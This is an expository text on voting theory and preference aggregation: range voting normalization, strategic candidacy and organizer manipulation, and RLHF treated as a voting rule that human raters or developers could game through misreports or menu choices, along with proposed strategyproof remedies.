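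In majority voting, for example, suppose three voters rank the candidates A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, and the rule breaks the deadlock in favor of A. If B withdraws, C beats A by two votes to one, so B gains by withdrawing if B prefers C to A. If the rule chose B or C instead, one of the two losing candidates could likewise change the winner by withdrawing.

The theorem covers rules that use rankings. Range voting avoids the problem if voters give each candidate the same score whoever else runs, because a withdrawal then leaves every other total unchanged. Relative utilitarianism still has the problem. In the vote by Dina, Eli and Fay, D came last but changed the winner from B to A. If D were a politician who preferred A to B, D would have benefited from running and losing.

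Green-Armytage estimated how often such incentives arise when voters are honest and candidates prefer rivals who are close to them in the spatial model. In 25 percent of plurality elections and 6 percent of Hare elections with five candidates, some loser could get a better result by withdrawing. In 6 percent of Borda count elections with two candidates and five more who might join, one of the five could get a better result by entering and losing. Green-Armytage left range voting out of these simulations and rates its exposure as minimal, because it is immune if voters score candidates against the full list of people who might run. But the study's own voting simulations stretch each voter's scores over the candidates in the race, which makes entry and exit matter.

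In the German data, with three candidates, the departure of one loser could have changed the winner in roughly one election in ten at most, compared with three in ten for a coordinated lie. Once a loser leaves, normalized range voting amounts to a majority vote between the remaining two candidates. The result changes only if a majority prefers the remaining loser to the original winner, which means the original winner was not a Condorcet winner. Normalized range voting elects the candidate with the highest total rating in 95.5 percent of the elections, and rules that always choose a Condorcet winner do so in about 95.2 percent. They agree whenever both elect that candidate, so they can disagree in at most about 9 percent of elections. Majority cycles, which are rare in these data, could add a little to this. But a departure needs only one person's decision, and a longer menu offers more candidates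 whose departure might help.

*Strategic Candidacy Equilibria for Common Voting Rules* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether candidates who enter or leave the race in response to each other settle on a stable field with the same winner as if everyone had run. Under Hare and most rules that award points by rank, there may be no such field once there are four candidates. The Copeland rule, which counts each candidate's head-to-head wins, always has one if the number of voters is odd, but several candidates acting together might still gain.

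Lang and colleagues also describe a 1969 referendum to name a new Canadian city. Residents had suggested both "Lakehead" and "The Lakehead", which split the vote, and "Thunder Bay" won. A name's sponsors can withdraw it, and they note that citizens who propose options on online democracy platforms can usually do the same. The incentives that candidates face can therefore also arise in decisions about names or playgrounds.

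### How Americans scored four or nine candidates

The simulations assume that honest voters, or the rule, stretch every set of scores to the ends of the scale. In *Comparing Voting Methods*, Igersheim, Durand and colleagues (2022) studied how people score when nobody stretches the scores for them. In the last days before the 2016 US presidential election, they asked 2,347 people to vote under several rules, including range voting with whole scores from 0 to 5. A random half saw the four party nominees, and the others saw those four plus Bernie Sanders, Ted Cruz, Michael Bloomberg, Evan McMullin and Darrell Castle.

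| Candidate | Average score, list of four | Average score, list of nine | Approval, list of four | Approval, list of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 2.33 | 2.32 | 50% | 40% |
| Trump | 1.89 | 2.00 | 42% | 34% |
| Johnson | 1.59 | 1.50 | 21% | 12% |
| Stein | 1.30 | 1.21 | 12% | 5% |

The longer list hardly changed the average scores of the shared candidates, and sampling error could account for the small differences. It lowered their approval rates considerably but didn't change their order under either rule. Sanders won the range vote on the long list with an average of 2.72, so the choice of list affected who won. This isn't a failure of independence, because Sanders won and so was not an irrelevant option.

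On the short list, 45 percent of the scores were neither 0 nor 5, and on the long list 48 percent were. Almost every score would have been 0 or 5 if people had exaggerated as the equilibrium theory predicts. On the short list, 15 percent of the scores were 5s, or about 0.6 per ballot, so at least 40 percent of the ballots can't have contained a 5. Many respondents therefore didn't normalize their ballots to use the whole scale, though Menton's remark that voters who want maximum influence will do so may be good advice.

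The survey also asked how much people honestly wanted each candidate to win, again from 0 to 5. Only a third of those answers were between 1 and 4, so people gave more extreme answers to this question than on the ballot. Igersheim and colleagues still find some signs of exaggeration. For example, people who honestly gave Clinton a 5 and Sanders less than 5 scored Sanders 0.65 points higher on the ballot.

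The wording of the questions may account for much of this. On the ballot, 0 meant "worse", but in the honest assessment it meant that the respondent did not want the candidate elected. Someone who didn't want Stein to be president could still have thought her better than the worst candidate on the list. All nine candidates on the long list averaged higher on the ballot than in the honest assessment, whereas a strategic voter would also have lowered some rivals' scores. The rise was 0.43 for both Stein and McMullin, who had no chance of winning, compared with 0.37 for Sanders.

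Other answers also suggest little strategic voting. When the long-list group could vote for only one candidate, about 5 percent chose someone other than their honest favorite. Of those who preferred Sanders to Clinton, about 4 percent voted for Clinton. But none of these votes counted, and nobody had campaigned under range voting. If parties had advised their supporters to give every rival a 0, people might have scored differently.

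The stable averages support range voting with raw scores, not range normalization. Under normalization, adding Sanders and Castle could have shrunk a person's gap between Clinton and Trump, just as D shrank Eli's and Fay's gaps between A and B. Igersheim and colleagues did not rescale anyone's scores, so their survey doesn't show whether normalization would have changed the order of the four. It does show that people weren't rescaling their own scores. A rule that rescales them therefore adds a dependence on the menu that was not in the ballots.

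### What the numbers on the scale do

An organizer also decides which numbers people may use as scores. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, tested four scales during the first round of the 2012 French presidential election: 0 and 1; −1, 0 and 1; 0, 1 and 2; and every whole number from 0 to 20. They found that people's scores on one scale were not simply stretched or shifted versions of their scores on another. Negative numbers had a symbolic effect, which was stronger for some candidates than for others.

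Two of these scales differ only in their labels, since subtracting 1 from 0, 1 and 2 gives −1, 0 and 1. If people responded only to the order and spacing of the numbers, both scales would give identical results after range normalization. But suppose some voters who would give a disliked candidate the lowest score on the 0-to-2 scale hesitate to write −1 on the other scale and choose the middle number instead. Normalization can't undo a change to only some of a voter's scores, so that candidate gets half a point from each of these voters, provided that they use both ends of the scale for other candidates.

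In *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2021) studied the effects of negative grades and longer scales in another experiment, run alongside the 2017 French election. They too found that adding a negative grade makes a difference. A longer scale lets people express more, but because of the effects they call regrettable, a council should fix the scale before anyone knows the options, for the same reason that it should fix the formula.

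### How hard the organizer's problem is

To defend against organizers, computer scientists have also proposed rules under which a successful plan exists but takes too long to find. Menton designed normalized range voting partly for this purpose. Under this rule, finding the right options to add or remove is NP-hard.

Menton also considers organizers who split an election into rounds. They can hold a first vote among some of the options, or divide the voters into two groups that each choose a finalist. *Towards completing the puzzle* (Erdélyi, Neveling and colleagues, 2021) adds replacement, where the organizer swaps some options or voters for the same number of others, which may look less suspicious because the total stays the same. In this table, "elect" means making a chosen option win, "block" means stopping one from winning, and "hard" means NP-hard.

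| What the organizer does | Plain, elect | Plain, block | Normalized, elect | Normalized, block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace options | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Split options into rounds, with first-round ties eliminated | Easy | Impossible | Hard | Hard |
| Split options into rounds, with tied options advancing | Impossible | Impossible | Hard | Hard |
| Add, remove or replace voters | Hard | Easy | Hard | Easy |
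| Split voters into two groups | Hard | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Of the 22 kinds of interference that Menton studied, 20 are hard under normalized range voting and only 4 under plain range voting. However, 9 are impossible under plain range voting, and none is under normalized range voting.

The two easy cases under normalized range voting are adding voters and removing voters to block an option, and replacing voters to block one is just as easy. To block C, the organizer picks a rival and swaps the voters who most strongly favor C over that rival for outsiders who most strongly favor the rival over C. Erdélyi and colleagues show that trying this with each rival finds a solution whenever one exists. Normalization doesn't complicate the method, because a person's scaled scores depend on the menu and not on who else votes.

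Changing the menu is harder because the effects of different options overlap. In Menton's main proof, the organizer wants W to beat C and can add options that each appeal to some blocs of voters. C loses points from a bloc once the menu contains an option that the bloc prefers to C, but loses no more from that bloc when a second such option is added. Every added option also takes some points from W. The organizer therefore needs a small set of options that includes, for every bloc, at least one the bloc prefers to C. Finding such a set is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard.

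An organizer with few possible additions can try every menu. Twenty possible additions give about a million menus, and an ordinary computer can total the scores for all of them in minutes. If the organizer has fifty possible additions but can include at most three, there are only 20,876 menus to check. Most councils and committees choose among fewer options than that, so the difficulty of the search hardly protects them. Trying every menu becomes impractical only when there are many possible additions and no tight limit on how many the organizer may use.

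Even a long list may be easy to exploit in practice. Menton suggests that approximate methods or patterns in real preferences might get around the difficulty, and an organizer needs only a plan that works, not the best one. Someone who wants to certify that no harmful addition exists has to rule out every combination, so the same difficulty can slow an honest auditor as well as a dishonest organizer.

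## When an AI system aggregates the reports

Developers who train an AI system on many people's judgments are running a kind of election, often without having chosen a voting rule. For chatbots, the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to a question and pick the one they think is better. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. The developers also choose the menu, which is the set of answers that raters compare.

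### Where the scale comes from

Raters who only pick between answers never write down a utility. Developers usually infer one with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that someone with utilities u picks x over y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(u(y) − u(x))).

The unit of utility therefore depends on how consistently people choose. A utility gap of 1 means picking the higher-utility option 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 4.6 means picking it 99 percent of the time. If developers fit the model to each rater separately and add up the utilities without rescaling them, a rater who chooses consistently counts for more than a less consistent rater with the same opinions. Raters can then gain influence by choosing more consistently than they would if they answered honestly.

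In ordinary RLHF, developers instead pool everyone's choices and fit a single reward model. Each choice counts once, however strongly the rater felt, as it would under range normalization with only those two answers on the menu. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that no method can always recover people's average utilities from pooled choices, even with two raters, two answers and unlimited data. Suppose half the raters prefer x by 10 and the other half prefer y by 1. Then x wins about 63 percent of comparisons, and the average gap in favor of x is 4.5. If the first half preferred x by 100, x would still win about 63 percent, but the average gap would be 49.5.

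*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a chatbot trained on pooled labels as optimizing an implicit aggregation rule. Building on work by Anand Siththaranjan and others, Procaccia and colleagues show that, under the standard fitting method, this rule ranks answers by average win rate, the share of raters who prefer an answer to a rival, averaged over all rivals. This is close to the Borda count.

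### When a false comparison pays

Suppose A, B and C are three answers in the town where 40 percent of people share Ann's utilities, 35 percent Bob's and 25 percent Cal's. If everyone picks honestly and without mistakes, A beats B in 65 percent of comparisons and C in 75 percent, for an average of 70 percent. B averages 55 percent and C 25 percent. If people like Bob instead claim to prefer C to A, A's average drops to 52.5 percent while B's stays at 55, so the reward model ranks B first.

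*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests using rules that elect the Condorcet winner instead, because they are less manipulable. In this example, the lie would create a majority cycle, because 60 percent would appear to prefer C to A. But a rule that breaks cycles by ignoring the narrowest majority would still choose A.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about RLHF. They prove that it is strategyproof if raters always pick the answer they prefer. The results differ because the trained model in their setup picks randomly between two answers at a time, which has the same effect on everyone's expected utility as drawing a rater and following that rater's choice. People like Bob who falsely chose C over A would get C more often when the choice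 is between those two, but would gain nothing when it is between A and B.

If a chatbot always gives the highest-ranked answer, however, the false comparison of A with C can decide whether B wins. Actual training falls between these two cases, because developers push the chatbot toward answers with high rewards but usually penalize it for moving too far from its original behavior.

The proof also assumes that each answer has a known list of features, that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of those features, and that raters see the same mix of questions as the finished model. Utilities then add up across questions, so a majority vote on each question is strategyproof as well. Hylland's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when people may have any utility function.

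A random dictatorship gives people no reason to lie, but it can produce a poor total. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when utilities have no common scale, there is no limit to how badly it can do compared with the best total. The worst cases arise when a few people have an enormous stake in a decision and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite outcome. They found no such pattern in real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where the loss was limited. But those data contain ordinary choices, and nobody tested whether people would lie.

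Among the 2,387 raters in the chatbot data, some would have been worse off under pooled RLHF than if the model had picked answers at random. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum utility for each rater and maximizing total utility subject to those minimums. This gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below their minimum. Raters then have a new reason to misreport, because they can gain weight by reporting preferences that make the planned model look harmful to them.

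### Groups that submit their own reward models

Normalization is explicit when groups submit whole reward models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider a company that adapts one language model for several groups, such as the hospitals in a city. Each group reports a non-negative reward for every possible output. The company rescales the rewards so that they add up to 1 or so that the highest is 1, and trains the model to maximize the groups' total expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. With the most common penalty, the trained model gives output x with a probability proportional to

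(original probability of x) × e^(total reported reward for x / λ),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Sun and colleagues prove that a group can gain by understating its reward for its worst output, whatever the others report, if it doesn't value all outputs equally and its lowest reward is above 0. For example, suppose two hospitals of equal size have rewards of (1, 0.7, 0.4) and (0.2, 1, 0.6) for outputs A, B and C. The original model gives each output equally often, λ is 0.5, the company scales the highest reward to 1, and the second hospital reports honestly.

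| First hospital's report | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | First hospital's expected reward | Second hospital's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.7, 0.4 (the truth) | 23% | 62% | 15% | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 1, 0.7, 0 | 25% | 68% | 7% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 51% | 34% | 15% | 0.81 | 0.53 |

The milder lie helps both hospitals because both like C less than B. With the stronger lie, the first hospital gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.22. When all the other numbers stay fixed, raising the report for one output steadily raises or steadily lowers the hospital's expected reward. At least one best report therefore contains only 0s and 1s, as in a large election under range normalization.

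A group can overstate its reward for its top output only under sum scaling, because the other method already sets that reward to 1. If the company rescales each hospital's rewards to add up to 1, the first hospital gets A 27 percent of the time when it reports honestly. If it instead puts all its points on A, it gets A 65 percent of the time, and its expected reward rises by about a fifth.

Scaling the worst output to 0 as well would prevent the simplest lie but leave the middle reward open to misreporting. Sun and colleagues prove that a beneficial lie still exists whenever a small change in one reported number would alter the group's expected reward, and they argue that this is nearly always the case.

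Their remedy is to charge each group for the loss it imposes on everyone else, which economists call a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment. The company works out how well the others would do if it trained the model without that group, counting the penalty as part of their result, and charges the group the difference between that and how well they do with it included. In the example, the first hospital pays 0.03 if it reports honestly, which leaves it with 0.69, and 0.22 if it reports (1, 0, 0), which leaves it with 0.59. The payment makes each group's net gain equal to the total for all groups minus an amount the group can't affect, so every group wants the company to maximize the true total.

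These payments also stop groups from exaggerating their size. But the proof assumes that a point of normalized reward is worth the same amount of money to everyone. A hospital that would pay ten times as much as other groups for its favorite output still has a reason to exaggerate. To calculate the payments, the company must repeat the training once for each group. It could avoid this by reusing models saved during the main training run, but then honesty would no longer be guaranteed to be each group's best strategy.

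Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Llama 2, an open language model, with simulated groups. In one setting, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or by shifting its reported rewards further from the other group's. With payments, neither lie benefited the group. In these tests, the company chose from a limited set of blended models, and no real group decided what to report.

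### One rater with a false dislike

Payments are hard to use when the reports come from thousands of raters. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) looks for rules that discourage lying without them. In one of its examples, two raters judge answers by two features, say humor and detail. The first rater cares only about humor and the second only about detail. Answer a has 0.5 of each, while answer b has 0.75 of humor and no detail. If both raters are honest, their scores add up to 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so a wins. If the first rater claims to dislike detail as much as he likes humor, a's total falls to 0.5 and b wins. He then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, but the true total drops by a quarter.

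Rescaling wouldn't have prevented this. If the developers first divide each rater's weights by the square root of the sum of their squares, b still wins, by 0.53 to 0.50.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single dishonest rater can do almost unlimited damage under one existing method by claiming a strong preference about a feature nobody cares about. They also prove that in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best total. Their proof turns the training problem into an election, where a strategyproof rule must follow one rater or choose between two fixed options. Choosing among such rules at random doesn't avoid the loss, because a random dictatorship never chooses an option that is everyone's second choice, even if it is excellent.

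They avoid this limit by assuming that developers can adjust each feature independently. Their method estimates each rater's weight for each feature from that rater's choices, then takes each feature's median weight across raters. To allow for estimation error, it chooses the behavior that does best under the least favorable weights consistent with the data.

If the estimates were exact, the method would set each feature to its upper limit when its median weight is positive and to its lower limit when it is negative. A rater who wants more humor can't get it by exaggerating, because an exaggerated weight still counts as only one positive weight. With n comparisons per rater and d features, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), if the comparisons cover the features well.

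With enough data, the method's result also approaches the best total as the number of raters grows, provided the median approaches the mean. That may not happen when opinion is lopsided. If 60 percent of raters give humor a weight of 0.1 and 40 percent give it −1, the median weight of 0.1 favors more humor, although the mean is −0.34. The paper proves all of these results but reports no experiments.

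### Limiting what one rater can change

A website with millions of videos has another problem, which is that each person rates only a few of them. Someone who has seen three poor videos and someone who has seen three excellent ones may both give scores from 0 to 1. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, prove that under mild conditions, no rule that scales each rater's scores separately can always recover opinions that everyone shares. Their own method, Mehestan, has four steps:

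1. Range-normalize each rater's scores over the options that person rated.
2. Stretch or shrink each rater's scores so that the gaps between options match those of other raters who scored the same options.
3. Move each rater's scores up or down to match other raters' in the same way.
4. Combine the scores for each option using a modified median.

Suppose everyone agrees that four videos are worth −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half of the raters score the first three, and after step 1 their scores are 0, 1/3 and 1. The other half score the last three, and their scores become 0, 2/3 and 1. The third video has a 1 from one half and a 2/3 from the other, although everyone agrees on its worth. Step 2 changes nothing, because both halves have a gap of 2/3 between the two videos they both scored. Step 3 lowers the first half's scores by 1/6 and raises the second half's by 1/6. Both halves now give the third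 video 5/6, and the four videos score −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6, with gaps proportional to those between the agreed values.

The modified median in step 4 limits how much influence a rater can have. An ordinary median lets a lone rater decide the score of a video that nobody else has seen. Mehestan instead picks the number z that minimizes

z² / 2L + the sum over raters of |z − score|,

where the first term holds z near 0 until enough people have pulled it away. Adding or removing one rater can move z by at most L. Similar limits apply in steps 2 and 3, and Allouah and colleagues tighten all of them so that one rater's total effect on any option never exceeds L.

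With L set to 0.1, ten fake accounts could still move a video by a full point, the whole width of one person's original scale. A smaller L gives more protection but requires more honest raters. The proof that Mehestan recovers shared opinions needs more than

(8/L) × (largest gap / smallest gap)²

raters per option. For the four videos with L at 0.1, that is 1,280.

The cap limits the effect of lying, but a rater may still benefit from it. Raters can exaggerate within the limit, and steps 2 and 3 give them a small influence on one another's scales. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether the method is strategyproof. They tested it on 150 simulated raters and 300 options, with malicious raters who all submitted the same random scores. A cap of 0.1 made the results much more accurate than no cap. But when each person rated very few options, range normalization followed by an ordinary median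 did better than Mehestan, because too few raters had scored the same options.

### Choosing which answers to compare

Developers can change the result by changing the menu of answers, without altering anyone's report. Ordinary RLHF ranks answers by average win rate, so an answer's rank depends on which other answers are on the menu.

Suppose the raters compare three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. Romance beats art in 60 percent of comparisons and beats food in 60 percent. Art beats food in 75 percent. Romance ranks first, with an average win rate of 60 percent compared with 57.5 percent for art. If the developers add a second, nearly identical description about food, romance still averages 60 percent, but art rises to about 63 percent and takes the lead, even though a majority still prefers romance in each pairing.

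Procaccia and colleagues produced the same kind of reversal with a language model. They used GPT-4o mini to write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and to play three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original answers gave romance the highest average reward. After they added near-copies, art received the highest reward. They caution that this doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble, since real answers to such a prompt may be more mixed.

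Their remedy is to weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. For example, possible answers can be represented as points in a square, with similar answers close together. If the menu contains answers at three of the corners, each gets a weight equal to the share of the square that is closer to it than to the other two. The weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside one of the corners with 0.375 leaves the original with 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Together they have 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. If the two food descriptions share one weight in this way, romance ranks first again.

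Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-copies can't change the rewards much under this method if similar answers have similar utilities for every rater and the data reflect the raters' true choice frequencies. In the Paris experiment, the average reward for each topic stayed roughly the same. But developers must decide what counts as a possible answer and how to measure similarity, so they still have some control over the weights.

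They also choose the raters. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF already assigns weights to people through the selection of raters, although nobody writes those weights down.

### Two scalings of the same weights

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of a policy for allocating donor hearts. Each result had figures for six measures, including life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the distance hearts travel. After about 40 comparisons per person, a program estimated the weight each person gave to each measure.

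The paper scales these weights in two ways. One makes the six weights add up to 1, and the other makes their squares add up to 1. The two scales are equivalent for a single person, but they give different results when we average the weights of several people.

Let w be a person's weights on the first scale and |w| the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The weights on the second scale are then w/|w|, so averaging on that scale multiplies each person's influence by 1/|w|. Since |w| is 1 for someone who cares about only one measure and 0.41 for someone who cares equally about all six, the second person gets 2.45 times as much influence as the first.

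Suppose there are two respondents, one who cares only about life years and one who cares equally about everything. The table shows their average weights, with each row adjusted to add up to 1.

| Scale used for averaging | Weight on life years | Weight on each of the other five measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Squares add up to 1 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

Suppose one policy gets the best possible score on life years and the worst on everything else, while a second policy does the reverse. The life-years policy wins by 0.58 to 0.42 on the first scale but loses by 0.59 to 0.41 on the second.

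The two scales correspond to range and variance normalization. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, so the gap in utility between the best and worst conceivable results is the sum of the weights. Setting that sum to 1 is therefore range normalization over all conceivable results. If the six measures are independent and have the same variance, the variance of a person's utility is proportional to |w|², so setting the sum of the squared weights to 1 is variance normalization.

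In both cases, the designers choose the reference set when they decide where each measure's scale begins and ends. Doubling the range for distance doubles everyone's weight on distance before normalization. On the first scale, the weight on life years would then fall from 1/2 to 1/3 for someone who cared equally about distance and life years, but would stay the same for someone who didn't care about distance.

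Zilberstein and colleagues report average weights on the first scale, including 0.37 for life years, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.04 for distance. In an appendix, they define the group's weights as an average on the second scale and note that the group must choose one normalization. Their averages and standard deviations imply that a typical respondent's |w| was about 0.6. Switching from the first scale to the second would therefore give someone with equal weights about 1.5 times the influence of a typical respondent, and someone with a single concern about 0.6 times.

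In simulations based on transplant records from 2019, a policy trained on the group's weights achieved 95 percent of the highest possible utility, compared with 66 percent for current US policy. Both percentages are calculated with the group's weights, so they would change with the scale. The study didn't test dishonest answers. A respondent who wanted to push the average toward life years could have answered every question as if only life years mattered.

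### Gaming outside the models

The theorems in these studies show that people could game an AI system by misreporting normalized preferences, and the experiments on false reports used simulated groups and raters. None of the studies documents this happening to a deployed system, but there is evidence that people mislead systems in related ways. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites findings that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave false answers to screening questions to get better-paid work. It also mentions weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to have more influence on a combined forecast. Allouah and colleagues cite organized campaigns to manipulate what social media recommends, and report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years.

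Hao and Duan propose giving more weight to raters whose past answers were accurate, and prove that raters in their model then do best by answering honestly. The method works for questions such as whether a road is congested, because road sensors later provide the correct answer, but there is no such check for a rater's opinion about which joke is funnier.

Developers could instead discard raters whose answers look unreliable, but this can change the result even when nobody is lying. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied two datasets of human ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful on 18.6 percent of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions, so they didn't cancel out. A developer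 who sets the cutoff for inconsistency can therefore change the results substantially while appearing only to clean the data.
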